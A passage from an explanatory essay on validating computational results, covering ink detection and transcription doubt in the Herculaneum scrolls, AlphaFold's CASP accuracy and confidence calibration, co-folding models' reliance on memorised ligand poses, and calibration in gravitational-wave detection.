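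### How the transcription records doubt

The transcription of PHerc. 1667, like the one from 2023, puts restored letters in square brackets. A dot under a letter means the traces fit that letter but could also fit something else. A dot with no letter above it stands for a trace that nobody can identify.

A phrase from another sealed scroll, PHerc. 846A, shows how much the marks matter. Vesuvius Challenge gives the reading τούτου ἀνθρώπου, "of this man", in its list of prizes for November 2026. The alpha and the pi of the second word have dots under them, and its last two letters are in brackets. Readers were therefore sure of ten of the 14 Greek letters, doubted two and supplied two that they could not see, but the English translation does not show which letters were doubtful or supplied.

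In PHerc. 1667, the first four columns show only traces, and many lines elsewhere break off after a few letters. Angelotti and colleagues also report that 33 of the 1,231 square centimetres they unwrapped remain undeciphered. That is less than 3% of the surface, but area is a poor measure of how much of the text is missing or doubtful.

These marks record only readers' doubts, so a letter gets no dot if a network draws a false stroke crisply. A dot also covers everything from slight hesitation to near guesswork, whereas the October 2023 panel sorted its letters into three levels of confidence.

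The team presented its first transcription at a conference in Naples in June 2026, and in the version of the study published that November, it credits several of the changes to scholars who attended. In column 14, the team had read some letters as the end of τελεῖν, "to complete", but now reads them as ἔχειν, "to have", with a chi in place of the lambda. In column 15, a damaged word ends in -υοντος. A note in June suggested that it might mean "being drunk", while the November note suggests "dissolving". In column 20, the June English translation completed a broken statement about happiness with the words "will be increased or diminished", but the November translation leaves it unfinished.

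The June version had marked all three places as uncertain, with a question mark, a "perhaps" or brackets, so readers had been warned. The changes also show how much a few strokes can alter the meaning of a line. The subject of the treatise did not change, because it is inferred from many words in many columns. Counting the letters that changed between the two versions would roughly show how often the first readings were unstable, but would miss mistakes that both versions share.

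### Ink visible in PHerc. Paris 4

The scan behind the 2023 readings had voxels 7.91 micrometres wide. Vesuvius Challenge's *PHerc. Paris 4*, a page of data on the scroll, lists a new scan made at ESRF in 2026 with voxels 2.4 micrometres wide, about 36 of which fit into one old voxel. At the new resolution, Angelotti and colleagues could see flakes of ink in cross-sections of the scroll, lying on the papyrus and brighter than the material around them.

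A scan is itself a reconstruction, and this one needed some processing before the ink stood out. Like the 2013 scans, it relied on phase contrast, which produces fringes at the edges of the material. A standard formula, Paganin phase retrieval, converts these fringes into differences in brightness. Without it, the contrast in the same slice is weak. The formula assumes a fixed ratio between how much the material shifts the X-ray waves and how much it absorbs them, which is a kind of prior. But no part of the formula was learned from ink, Greek letters or what anyone had read in 2023.

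The visible deposits coincide with the text that the 2023 networks detected. If one of those networks had marked a fibre as a stroke, the new scan should show a fibre there with no ink on it. The new scan also came from a different accelerator, so a local flaw in the old data would be unlikely to recur in the same place. This is the strongest evidence so far that the writing is real, and nobody had to open the scroll to get it.

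The old and new images may still share one source of error. Vesuvius Challenge's list of ink images from the new scan includes sheets with identifiers dated 2023, which suggests that the team reused some of the old tracings. If one of those tracings had slipped from one layer to another, the new image would contain the same error.

The ink visible in a few cross-sections was not enough to read a page, so the team trained a three-dimensional network to mark ink throughout the scroll. This network is less independent of earlier work than the visible flakes are. To prepare its training data, an expert picked out 256 small blocks of the scan that contained visible ink. A second network, trained without labels, produced a numerical description of each block of papyrus. The team averaged the descriptions of those 256 blocks and scored the rest of the volume by similarity to the average. They then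 kept only the places that a separate ink detector had also marked. That detector had been trained on ink annotations from flattened sheets of eight scrolls, including PHerc. Paris 4.

Multiplying the two signals would usually remove from the labels any false stroke inherited from earlier annotations, unless the spot also resembled the ink the expert had picked. But it would also tend to omit real ink that the older detector had missed. The team trained a new network on the combined labels, replaced the older detector with it, and repeated the process. In the last stage, the labels came entirely from the networks' predictions. The finished page is therefore reasonable evidence against false strokes in the 2023 text, but much weaker evidence about missing ones.

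Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) announced that the ink from the new scan matches the 2023 text "one-to-one". Neither the announcement nor the study reports how many letters were compared or how many differed, so there is no published error rate for individual characters. The winning entry in 2023 had more than 2,000 characters, so if 1% were wrong, there would be about 20 incorrect letters, yet the two images would look the same at a glance. To measure the error rate, papyrologists who had not read the 2023 text could transcribe the same columns from the visible ink alone, and someone else could count the differences from the 2023 text.

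There is plenty of material for such a test, since the team unwrapped about 140 columns of this scroll from the new scan just before the June announcement, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027*. The data are public, and anyone may examine and test them. Until 25 June 2027, however, outsiders need permission from the project, the institution that holds the scroll or the designated scholars to publish transcriptions or formal analyses based on them. This gives the designated scholars time to prepare the first edition, but it also means that an outside group that found errors in the reading could be unable to publish them for a year.

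Ink can be seen directly in parts of this scroll, but not everywhere. The title region shows no detectable ink, possibly because the scribe used a different kind, and the top rows are physically missing. Ink visibility also varies between scrolls. Before the finer scan of PHerc. 1667, Vesuvius Challenge's *Summer haze comes with ink* reported that the team had been puzzled for months because they could read ink in two of their first five scrolls but not in the other three.

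### Relief on opened fragments

It would help to know what the networks respond to. One proposal is that they detect changes that ink makes to the shape of the surface. Angelotti, Nicolardi and colleagues (2026), in *Ink Detection from Surface Topography of the Herculaneum Papyri*, tested this on 16 letters from three opened papyri. They measured the surface height every 0.34 micrometres with an optical instrument and trained a network to find the ink from the heights alone. They compared its output with masks that people had drawn on aligned photographs.

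On letters kept out of training, the median Dice score was 0.89. The instrument fails to record a height at some points, and the network could have used these gaps to locate letters if they were more common on ink. The researchers ruled this out by showing that the gaps were about equally common on ink and on bare papyrus. Ink therefore leaves a physical relief that a network can detect without any information about density or chemistry.

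The relief is very fine. When the researchers averaged the heights into coarser pixels and retrained the network, the median score fell to 0.75 at about 1 micrometre and 0.52 at about 2 micrometres. It hardly changed at coarser resolutions and was still 0.47 at 10.88 micrometres. That score may reflect little information, because a network that marked everything as ink would also score 0.47 if ink covered 31% of the image. The scans of the sealed scrolls have 2.4-micrometre voxels, a size at which relief was of little use on these samples. Relief measured on an open surface supports the idea that ink is physically detectable, but it cannot by itself explain how the networks detected ink in PHerc. 1667. They may also have used differences in brightness or texture inside the sheet.

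The signal also varied from one papyrus to another. The researchers trained on two papyri and tested on the third, at the finest resolution. The median score was 0.82 for PHerc. 250 and 0.76 for PHerc. 248, but only 0.48 for PHerc. 500P2. These figures are rough because there were only four or five samples from each papyrus, but they suggest that a network's accuracy on one papyrus may not apply to the next.

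The same question arises for X-ray scans of sealed scrolls. Youssef Nader set up automated AI agents to improve the ink networks, and gave one the goal of making them work across scrolls. Vesuvius Challenge's *We are cooking* reports that this agent almost doubled the Dice score on PHerc. 1667 with a network trained only on PHerc. 139. This is encouraging because nothing traced in PHerc. 1667 was used in training. But the report does not give the score itself, and a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 would be a much stronger result than a rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

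PHerc. 1667 is sealed, so its labels must have come from people's markings or from earlier networks, and the score measures agreement with those labels. Also, if the agent tried many designs and kept the ones that scored best on PHerc. 1667, the same scroll was used both to select the designs and to test them. A fair estimate would require a third scroll that the agent had never used for scoring, or preferably an opened fragment with an infrared photograph.

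### What a familiar phrase adds

Readers of a sealed scroll can also check whether the words make sense together. In PHerc. 139, phrases from several turns of the scroll include "without providence" and "invisible entities", which suit a work called *On Gods*. A title and body text produced by chance would be unlikely to fit so well. But a papyrologist who knows the title is more likely to find gods and providence in a damaged line, so the fit is the strongest evidence when the reader did not know the title.

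PHerc. 306B shows that the problem arises even for single letters. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) describes how the organisers awarded a prize for the first text from this scroll. The target was ten letters within four square centimetres, the same as for the first letters of 2023. The organisers reviewed 25 submissions, and several teams had worked on exactly the same area. Some came close, with seven, eight or nine letters.

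For almost a month, several submissions had shown the letters τοδιαυτο. The traces after them were too faint for the papyrologists, who considered mu and nu, to agree on. Then Liam Warner, a software engineer, and Nicola Bodill, a student of ancient languages, submitted a slightly clearer image. It showed a stroke rising diagonally from the foot of the next letter's left side, as in an alpha earlier in the line. The papyrologists now agreed on two letters, alpha and iota. In Greek capitals, ΑΙ can look much like Μ or Ν, and ancient copyists confused them too. The new reading brought the unbroken run of undotted letters to ten.

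Bodill had already noted in the submission that the line could be read τὸ δι᾽ αὑτὸ αἱρετόν, "that which is in itself desirable". Aristotle and Sextus Empiricus use similar expressions, and Philodemus has a close parallel in *On Anger*. However, four of the last five letters of αἱρετόν have dots under them.

The parallels are evidence for the reading. If an author has written "that which is in itself", a word for "desirable", which begins with alpha and iota, is a likely continuation in a philosophical text. Suppose the known phrase makes these two letters ten times as probable as a mu, and the strokes in the image also favour them by ten to one. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 100 to 1.

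The image and the expectation of a familiar phrase may not be independent evidence. Bodill has spent hundreds of hours marking ink by hand to train networks. Anyone who does that work and knows Greek could unintentionally label a faint trace to fit a familiar phrase. After retraining, the stroke would look clearer, and the papyrologists would take that as support for the phrase. In the worst case, the image would add no evidence beyond the expectation, and the odds would be 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. Henderson and Nicolardi do not report that this happened, and the match with the earlier alpha is a specific visual reason for the reading. But no one can tell from the finished image alone whether expectation influenced the labels.

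Choosing the most legible of many images carries a similar risk. When several teams process the same faint traces, some outputs will contain a sharper stroke by chance, and a prize for readability rewards those outputs whether or not the stroke is real. The agreement on τοδιαυτο is stronger evidence because several teams found those letters separately, although they all used the same scan.

Familiar phrases can also make a new text look more like the old ones than it is. Scholars want to read these scrolls partly because they may contain writing that survives nowhere else, but a reader guided by parallels is likely to replace an unusual word with a common one. To test the disputed letters in PHerc. 306B, the organisers could retrain the winning network without any labels from that spot and see whether the diagonal stroke remains. They could then cover the first eight letters and show the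 traces to papyrologists who have not seen the line.

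## Testing AlphaFold on protein structures not yet published

Protein scientists can often check a program's prediction by measuring the protein's shape in a laboratory, whereas nobody can unroll PHerc. 1667 to check whether its readers were right. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are part of the chain, and most proteins work only when folded into a particular three-dimensional shape. The sequence of residues is easy to read, but determining the shape by experiment takes months or years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which describes the second version of a program from the AI company DeepMind. By then, laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences, and deposited them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank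 (PDB).

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related sequences and lining them up. If two residues that are far apart in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, so the alignment contains indirect evidence about the shape. A neural network trained on structures from the PDB turns this evidence into atomic positions, then refines them by feeding its output back in several times. In the terms used for scans and scrolls, the sequences are the data and the PDB supplies the prior.

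### How CASP keeps the answers hidden

In the early 1990s several groups announced rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did not work well in practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structure. To rule this out, a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland set up a contest in 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since.

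Laboratories that have solved a protein structure but not released it, or expect to solve one soon, give the protein's sequence to the organisers of the CASP contest, who publish it as a target. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The organisers then pass the predictions and the measured structure to independent assessors, who see a number in place of each team's name. CASP (2026) also bars assessors from competing in the part of the contest they judge.

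In this held-out check, sometimes nobody has solved the protein's structure yet when the predictions arrive. *Target highlights in CASP14* reports that laboratories proposed 65 proteins and complexes for the 2020 contest, and the organisers cancelled eight because nobody had solved them in time. The check is more direct than calibrating an ink detector on opened papyrus fragments, because the laboratory measures the same protein that the teams predicted.

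Even when a target's structure is unpublished, the PDB may already contain the structure of a close relative. CASP therefore separates targets that have a detectable relative of known structure from those that do not. This sorting cannot remove the bias that comes from scoring only proteins whose structures some laboratory managed to measure. Proteins that do not crystallise, or that never settle into one shape, are less likely to become targets, so CASP scores provide little information about them.

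### The GDT_TS score

To score a prediction, assessors lay it over the measured structure and compare the positions of one carbon atom in each residue, the alpha carbon. They work out what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The main CASP score, GDT_TS, is the mean of the four percentages:

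GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a prediction places 60% of residues within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å. Its score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4, or 82. A residue within 1 Å counts towards all four percentages, while one 7 Å off counts only towards the last. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues say that a score near 20 is little better than random, and that at about 50 the chain follows the right overall course. Above 80 the details are increasingly correct, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

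If the protein in the example has 300 residues, six of them are more than 8 Å from where they should be. The score is the same whether those six form a loose end of the chain or the pocket where a drug binds. GDT_TS also ignores side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another and do much of a protein's chemistry.

### AlphaFold 2 in 2020 and the contests since

At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best entries scored below 60. Jumper and colleagues report a median error of 0.96 Å for AlphaFold 2, compared with 2.8 Å for the next-best method. Both medians cover 87 domains, the compact units into which many proteins fold, and exclude the worst-fitting 5% of each domain.

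DeepMind also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had deposited after the cut-off for its training data, leaving out those with close relatives in the training set. The median error was 1.46 Å. This test was harder in one respect because it scored whole chains, where a small error in the angle between two domains can misplace hundreds of residues.

Part of AlphaFold 2's training resembled the repeated labelling of the scrolls. DeepMind used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions as pseudo-labels, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and real structures. This could have reinforced the first network's mistakes. But unlike the team reading PHerc. 1667, DeepMind could measure the effect on proteins with known structures outside the training set, and found that the procedure improved accuracy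 considerably.

The most recent contest, CASP17, closed to predictions in September 2026. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, according to the Xinhua news agency report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026). The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their outputs. First place shows that a team's predictions were closer to the measured structures than its rivals' were, but not how close they were.

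Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that scores for single proteins hardly rose between 2022 and the previous contest, CASP16, in 2024. The organisers believe that most predictions are now about as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows. Large proteins remain difficult to predict. The best score was below 90 for 21 of the separately assessed structures or parts of structures, and 18 of these came from proteins with at least 500 residues.

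The measured structures contain errors too. After comparing predictions with experimental data, a CASP16 assessor suggested improvements to three of the laboratories' structures. So when a prediction and a measured structure disagree, the error is usually, but not always, in the prediction.

Results were worse for proteins joined to other molecules. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* finds that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy. Antibodies attached to their targets were especially hard to predict, probably because the two partners have not evolved together, so an alignment of related sequences contains little evidence about where they touch. For RNA, which has far fewer known structures than proteins do, nearly all predictions were poor unless the PDB contained a related structure.

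Some CASP16 figures also suggest better accuracy than a user would get. When the organisers describe progress in the field, they often use the best entry for each target from any team, which only someone who has the answer can pick out. For single proteins, the best individual team was only slightly behind this composite, so the difference matters little, but it matters a good deal for harder problems.

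### A crystal that had resisted for almost a decade

During CASP14 the assessors knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427. Its entries were so accurate that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory, which was also assessing entries, could check this with a receptor protein from a single-celled organism, which had no solved structure that anyone could have leaked. The laboratory had X-ray data from crystals of the protein but had been unable to turn the data into a structure for almost ten years.

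The obstacle was crystallography's phase problem. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots, and a detector records how bright each spot is but not the phase, the point each wave had reached in its cycle when it arrived. Crystallographers need both brightness and phase to calculate where the atoms are.

One solution is molecular replacement, in which crystallographers start from a structure they expect to be similar. They use a computer to position it in the crystal, calculate the phases it would produce, and combine these with the measured brightnesses. This gives them an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons, and so the atoms, are. If the starting structure is roughly right, the map also shows atoms that were missing from the structure or in the wrong place. They correct the structure and repeat the calculation.

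The laboratory readily solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's prediction, which scored about 80. Lupas and colleagues write that the other entries had too many local errors to be good starting points, but *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* (McCoy, Sammito and Read, 2022) reports that predictions from several teams worked. Because these accounts conflict, the episode is weaker evidence of AlphaFold 2's lead over its rivals than of its accuracy. The evidence of accuracy is strong because the X-ray data were older than the prediction and played no part in making it.

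This test risks some circularity. Because the phases come from the model, the map can show features of the model that are not in the crystal, just as an average of noisy electron microscope images can come to resemble the reference used to align them. Crystallographers guard against this by setting aside a small share of the spots while they adjust the model, then checking how well the finished model predicts the brightness of those spots. The free R value measures the disagreement, and a high value suggests that the model fits only the data used to build it.

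McCoy and colleagues also used AlphaFold 2's predictions to try to solve 34 crystal structures from CASP14, and solved 31 fully and two in part. The prediction failed for one protein, which forms a single long helix and coils around copies of itself, but they could solve that structure with a short generic helix. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a larger trial on 215 recent structures. The original researchers had obtained the phases by extra experiments, which suggests that molecular replacement with the structures then available had failed. With AlphaFold predictions, molecular replacement worked for 208 of the 215. Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden (2024), in *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*, tested another large set using AlphaFold 2 and other approaches, and could not solve 3% of the structures.

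However, molecular replacement tolerates quite large errors. It typically works if the starting structure is within about 1.5 Å of the true one on average, and it can work when only half the atoms are that close to their correct positions. The 208 successes are good evidence that AlphaFold gets the overall shape of most proteins right, but they don't show whether a given side chain points the right way.

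### How well AlphaFold estimates its own error

AlphaFold also gives every residue a confidence score, which estimates a measure of accuracy called the local distance difference test, or LDDT. To calculate the LDDT, researchers take pairs of atoms that lie near each other in the measured structure and compare their distances with those in the prediction. They find the fraction of distances that match to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and average the four fractions. They do not need to lay one structure over the other.

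Calculating the true LDDT requires the measured structure. During training, one part of the AlphaFold network learned to predict the LDDT from the network's internal description of each residue. For a new protein, this part produces a predicted LDDT, or pLDDT, on a scale of 0 to 100. DeepMind treats a score above 90 as very high confidence and a score below 50 as very low.

Jumper and colleagues compared the predicted and true scores of 10,795 chains, using only the alpha carbons. The line that best fitted the results was:

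true LDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 would therefore have a true score of about 88.6 on average, so pLDDT overstated accuracy only slightly. It was less reliable for individual chains, where its correlation with the true score was 0.76, meaning it accounted for about 58% of the variation in accuracy between chains. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that pLDDT is also well calibrated for individual residues, based on 2.8 million residues from recent structures held out of training.

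In one CASP16 test, teams received about 8,000 predictions for each target and had to identify the most accurate without seeing the answer. Predictions chosen by AlphaFold 2's own score typically had an LDDT 0.02 below that of the best prediction available, on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 below for the best outside methods.

These results apply to the accuracy of a residue's surroundings, and *Fold or flop* stresses that pLDDT reflects only local accuracy. If AlphaFold folds both halves of a protein correctly but sets them at the wrong angle to each other, a high pLDDT will still be correct for most residues. High scores therefore don't guarantee that the whole shape is right.

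A low confidence score can mean either that AlphaFold failed to find a region's shape or that the region is disordered, meaning it has no fixed shape. Only 36% of residues in AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins have very high confidence, and many of the low scores probably fall in disordered regions. Low confidence is correct for those residues, even though AlphaFold still draws a definite path for the chain.

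### Comparing predictions with experimental maps

Most tests of AlphaFold compare its predictions with structures in the PDB. But a deposited structure is an interpretation, a model that a crystallographer has built to fit an electron density map, parts of which may be blurred. Some scientists have suggested that where AlphaFold and a deposited structure disagree, AlphaFold might be right.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* by going back to the X-ray data. They took the 215 structures from the larger molecular replacement trial, which dated from December 2021 to May 2022, and made new density maps without using the deposited models. They started from AlphaFold's predictions, rebuilt each model to fit the data, used the rebuilt model to guide a new prediction, and repeated these steps. They kept the 102 maps whose models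 had a free R value of 0.30 or lower, and compared each one with the deposited model and with AlphaFold's first prediction, which was made without the X-ray data.

The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the deposited models, where 1 is a perfect match. Any bias left over from making the maps should have favoured AlphaFold, so the result is convincing evidence against the suggestion that its predictions are generally better than the deposited structures. The deposited models also had an advantage, because their makers had fitted them to the same X-ray data, so 0.86 is best read as the level a careful fit achieves rather than an independent measure of their accuracy.

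Some of the gap came from predictions that were slightly bent or had a domain out of position. When the researchers smoothly warped each prediction towards the deposited model, the average correlation rose to 0.67. The remaining difference came from local errors.

They also measured how far each alpha carbon was from its position in the deposited model. As a control, they made the same comparison between pairs of measured structures of the same protein crystallised in two different arrangements.

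| Comparison | Median difference | More than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| AlphaFold, pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| AlphaFold, pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| AlphaFold, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Residues with higher confidence clearly tended to have smaller errors, but one in ten residues with very high confidence was still more than 2 Å off. About 86% of the residues had very high confidence, 10% scored between 80 and 90, and 2% fell into each of the lower groups. Roughly 130 of every 1,000 residues were therefore more than 2 Å off, and 86 of those had very high confidence. A user who checked only the low-scoring regions would have missed about two-thirds of the large errors.

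This is consistent with pLDDT's good calibration. The researchers measured distances after superimposing whole structures, so a residue in a slightly rotated domain counts as an error even when everything around it is correct. The control also shows that some large differences arise because proteins change shape from one crystal to another.

To test side chains separately, Terwilliger and colleagues attached AlphaFold's predicted side chains to the backbone of the deposited model. They excluded residues with a pLDDT below 70 and those touching a neighbouring protein in the crystal. About 20% of the remaining side chains differed from the deposited ones by at least 1.5 Å, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the map. In the control pairs, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold's side chain was also incompatible with the map for 53 (7%) of the 733 residues important enough to be discussed by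 name in the publications describing these structures.

DeepMind had already published similar estimates, so the developers and their critics largely agreed about how often the program was wrong. DeepMind expected about 7% of side chains to be turned by at least 40 degrees where confidence was very high, and about 30% where pLDDT was between 70 and 90. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating a prediction as a very useful hypothesis, and doing the experiment when a conclusion depends on a detail.

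### Small molecules and familiar answers

Many drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that fit into a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold 2 does not include ligands in its predictions. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3 (released in 2024), Boltz-1 and Chai-1, predict a protein and its ligand together. The predicted position and shape of the ligand is called its pose. A common standard, which *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) describes, counts a pose as correct if its atoms are on average within 2 Å of their measured positions.

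The CASP16 organisers ran AlphaFold 3 themselves on data from two drug companies, and it beat every team that entered. Its median error was just over 1 Å, but some bad failures raised the average to nearly 2 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want an error below 1 Å. Only about half the predictions would meet that standard. Most of the complexes, 189 out of 228, involved a single protein, autotaxin. The PDB already contained the proteins with other ligands attached, along with fragments of many of the new ligands, so AlphaFold 3 may have done well by adapting poses from its training data.

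The Runs N' Poses benchmark, by Škrinjar and colleagues, measures how much such familiarity helps. It contains 2,600 complexes that postdate the models' training cut-off, each scored for similarity to the training data. The score depends on how much of the ligand's volume a training ligand would also occupy, and whether chemical features such as charged groups and rings coincide. A training ligand counts for less if it binds elsewhere on the protein.

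Accuracy drops sharply as similarity falls, whereas a model that had learned the general chemistry of binding should stay reasonably accurate. According to *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026), the benchmark shows that the models largely memorise ligand poses. An earlier comparison, *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024), found that co-folding models generally did better than older methods but still struggled with new kinds of pose.

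The drop alone does not prove memorisation, since unfamiliar ligands might also be larger or more flexible and so harder for any method. Examining the wrong poses is one way to separate the two explanations. Runs N' Poses gives each complex one similarity score, based on the measured pose. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* extends the score to every pose a model produces. If a wrong pose closely matches one from the training data, memorisation is a much better explanation than difficulty.

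An overall success rate can hide a model's failure on complexes unlike its training data, because the test set contains so few of them. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compares four models on complexes with less than 20% similarity to the training data, but all four produced predictions for only 83 of these. A model that failed on all 83 and succeeded on 80% of the others would still score 77% on the full benchmark.

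A pose can also be close to the right position and yet chemically impossible. Two atoms may overlap, a bond may be too long, or the ligand may be a mirror image of the real molecule. PoseBusters, a software package, checks for such faults. Many of its checks need no measured structure, so chemists can run them on a prediction even when nobody knows the correct pose. But they cannot detect a realistic ligand in the wrong pocket. Passing them is also weaker evidence once developers build similar rules into their programs. Boltz-1x, for example, uses physical constraints to steer its predictions, so its output looks realistic whether or not the pose is right.

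Developers have responded with models that score better on both counts. *Pearl* (2025) reports that its model produced an accurate and physically valid pose for 85.2% of the complexes in Runs N' Poses, against 74.4% for AlphaFold 3 and 74.3% for Boltz-1x. Adding the validity checks lowered Pearl's score by only 0.7 percentage points. These figures credit a model if the best of its five poses is correct, but a chemist without the answer would not know which one to choose. In a stricter comparison on a separate set of complexes, a randomly chosen Pearl pose was correct about 8% more often, in relative terms, than AlphaFold 3's highest-confidence pose.

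Choosing among poses is difficult because the models' confidence scores seem much less useful here than pLDDT is for single proteins. *Pyrite* (2026) examined three newer models, Boltz-2, Protenix and ESMFold2, and found that their confidence scores barely beat chance at ranking different poses of the same ligand. Another approach is to generate many poses and see whether they agree. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) tests this on 2,371 protein and ligand pairs from Runs N' Poses, with 25 poses from each model, and concludes that agreement is a sign of accuracy. This check is most needed for unfamiliar ligands, but it also requires the most caution there, because a model could return the same incorrect, memorized pose 25 times.

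New measurements would help more than further analysis of old ones. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes the release of 717 new structures of proteins with ligands attached, for testing these models. The wider OpenBind project aims to produce 500,000 within five years. Developers will want to train on such data, but any structures they train on can no longer serve as a held-out check. CASP17 again included protein–ligand complexes, and for the first time the organisers assessed how well teams estimated the accuracy of their own poses.

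### Removing the pocket

A perturbation test can show more directly whether a model is using chemistry or recalling memorized structures, by changing the protein so that the memorized pose should be wrong. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill published such a test of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. They used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In one version they removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place by replacing the residues lining the binding pocket with glycine, which has almost no side chain. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulky side chain should fill much of the pocket. The models still largely placed ATP where it binds in the natural protein, and its atoms sometimes collided with those of the altered residues.

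The result is hard to explain if the models work out binding from the forces between atoms. One likely reason for it is that the altered sequence still resembles the natural one almost everywhere, so a search for related proteins will find mostly the same relatives, nearly all of which have an intact pocket. The models also trained on complexes from the PDB, where the ligand has nearly always bound, so they had few if any examples of a ligand that does not fit.

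The test is somewhat unfair to co-folding models because they have to place the ligand somewhere, even if it would not bind. A pose in the old pocket would therefore be tolerable if the model gave it very low confidence. No one measured the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the expected result comes from chemical reasoning. That reasoning is stronger for the phenylalanine substitutions, which leave ATP too little room, than for the glycine substitutions, where ATP might still bind weakly to the backbone.

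Pockets also change in nature, usually by one or two residues at a time. Bacteria and tumours often become resistant to a drug through a mutation that stops the drug from binding. A model that still predicted the original pose would miss this change, and its prediction would probably pass every check for valid chemistry if the new residue left enough room for the drug.

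## Testing gravitational-wave detections with planted signals and shifted data

A laboratory can measure a protein to check the shape AlphaFold predicted, but astronomers cannot look again at two black holes that have already merged. They know about the merger only from its gravitational waves, which stretch and squeeze space as they pass. When the first confirmed signal reached Earth in 2015, it changed a length of 4 kilometres by about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton, and the raw record contained noise roughly a thousand times larger. Astronomers had to show that this pattern came from space. Almost every physicist had come to reject an earlier famous claim in the field.

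### Weber's claims and the experimenter's regress

In the 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber built the first gravitational-wave detectors, heavy metal cylinders that should ring when a wave passes. Around 1970 he reported detecting waves, but other groups built similar detectors and could not reproduce his results. In 1972 the sociologist Harry Collins travelled across North America to interview the physicists involved, and he returned in 1975. Collins (2011) recalls in *Gravity's Ghost* that by about 1975 nobody believed Weber, who defended his results until he died in 2000.

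Collins argued that the failed replications alone could not settle the matter. To know whether a detector works, physicists must check that it gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching Earth, and they can learn that only from a working detector. Someone who believed in the waves could therefore blame the critics' detectors, while a skeptic could blame Weber's. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins dates the argument to a 1975 paper and its name, the experimenter's regress, to 1985. In his view, physicists escaped this circular reasoning partly because one forceful critic persuaded them to treat Weber's results as flawed.

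The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration offers a better way out. Experimenters can give a detector a small, known push and check whether the detector registers it. If the detector reliably picks up pushes of a certain size but records nothing similar for months, waves of that size are probably not arriving. This planted-signal test gives physicists a reason to trust a detector before they know whether the waves exist.

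Collins answered that calibration assumes the push is a good substitute for a gravitational wave. In notes on his fieldwork published by Cardiff University, he writes that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting calibration with electrical forces. Other physicists had calibrated detectors with moving weights, such as rotating dumbbells, whose gravity pulled on the cylinder. Weber could have rejected those tests too, because the pull of a nearby weight is not a wave.

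Collins is right that no planted signal is identical to a real one. But anyone who rejects the calibration has to explain why a cylinder would respond to a wave and not to an equally strong push, and that explanation can also be tested. Calibration could not force Weber to give up, but it made his position much harder to defend. He proposed a new theory in 1984, and Franklin reports in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that virtually all physicists still rejected his claim.

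### Searching for a predicted shape

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, at Hanford in Washington state and Livingston in Louisiana. Each has two 4-kilometre arms at right angles and uses a laser to compare their lengths. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light, so it reaches the two sites no more than 10 milliseconds apart.

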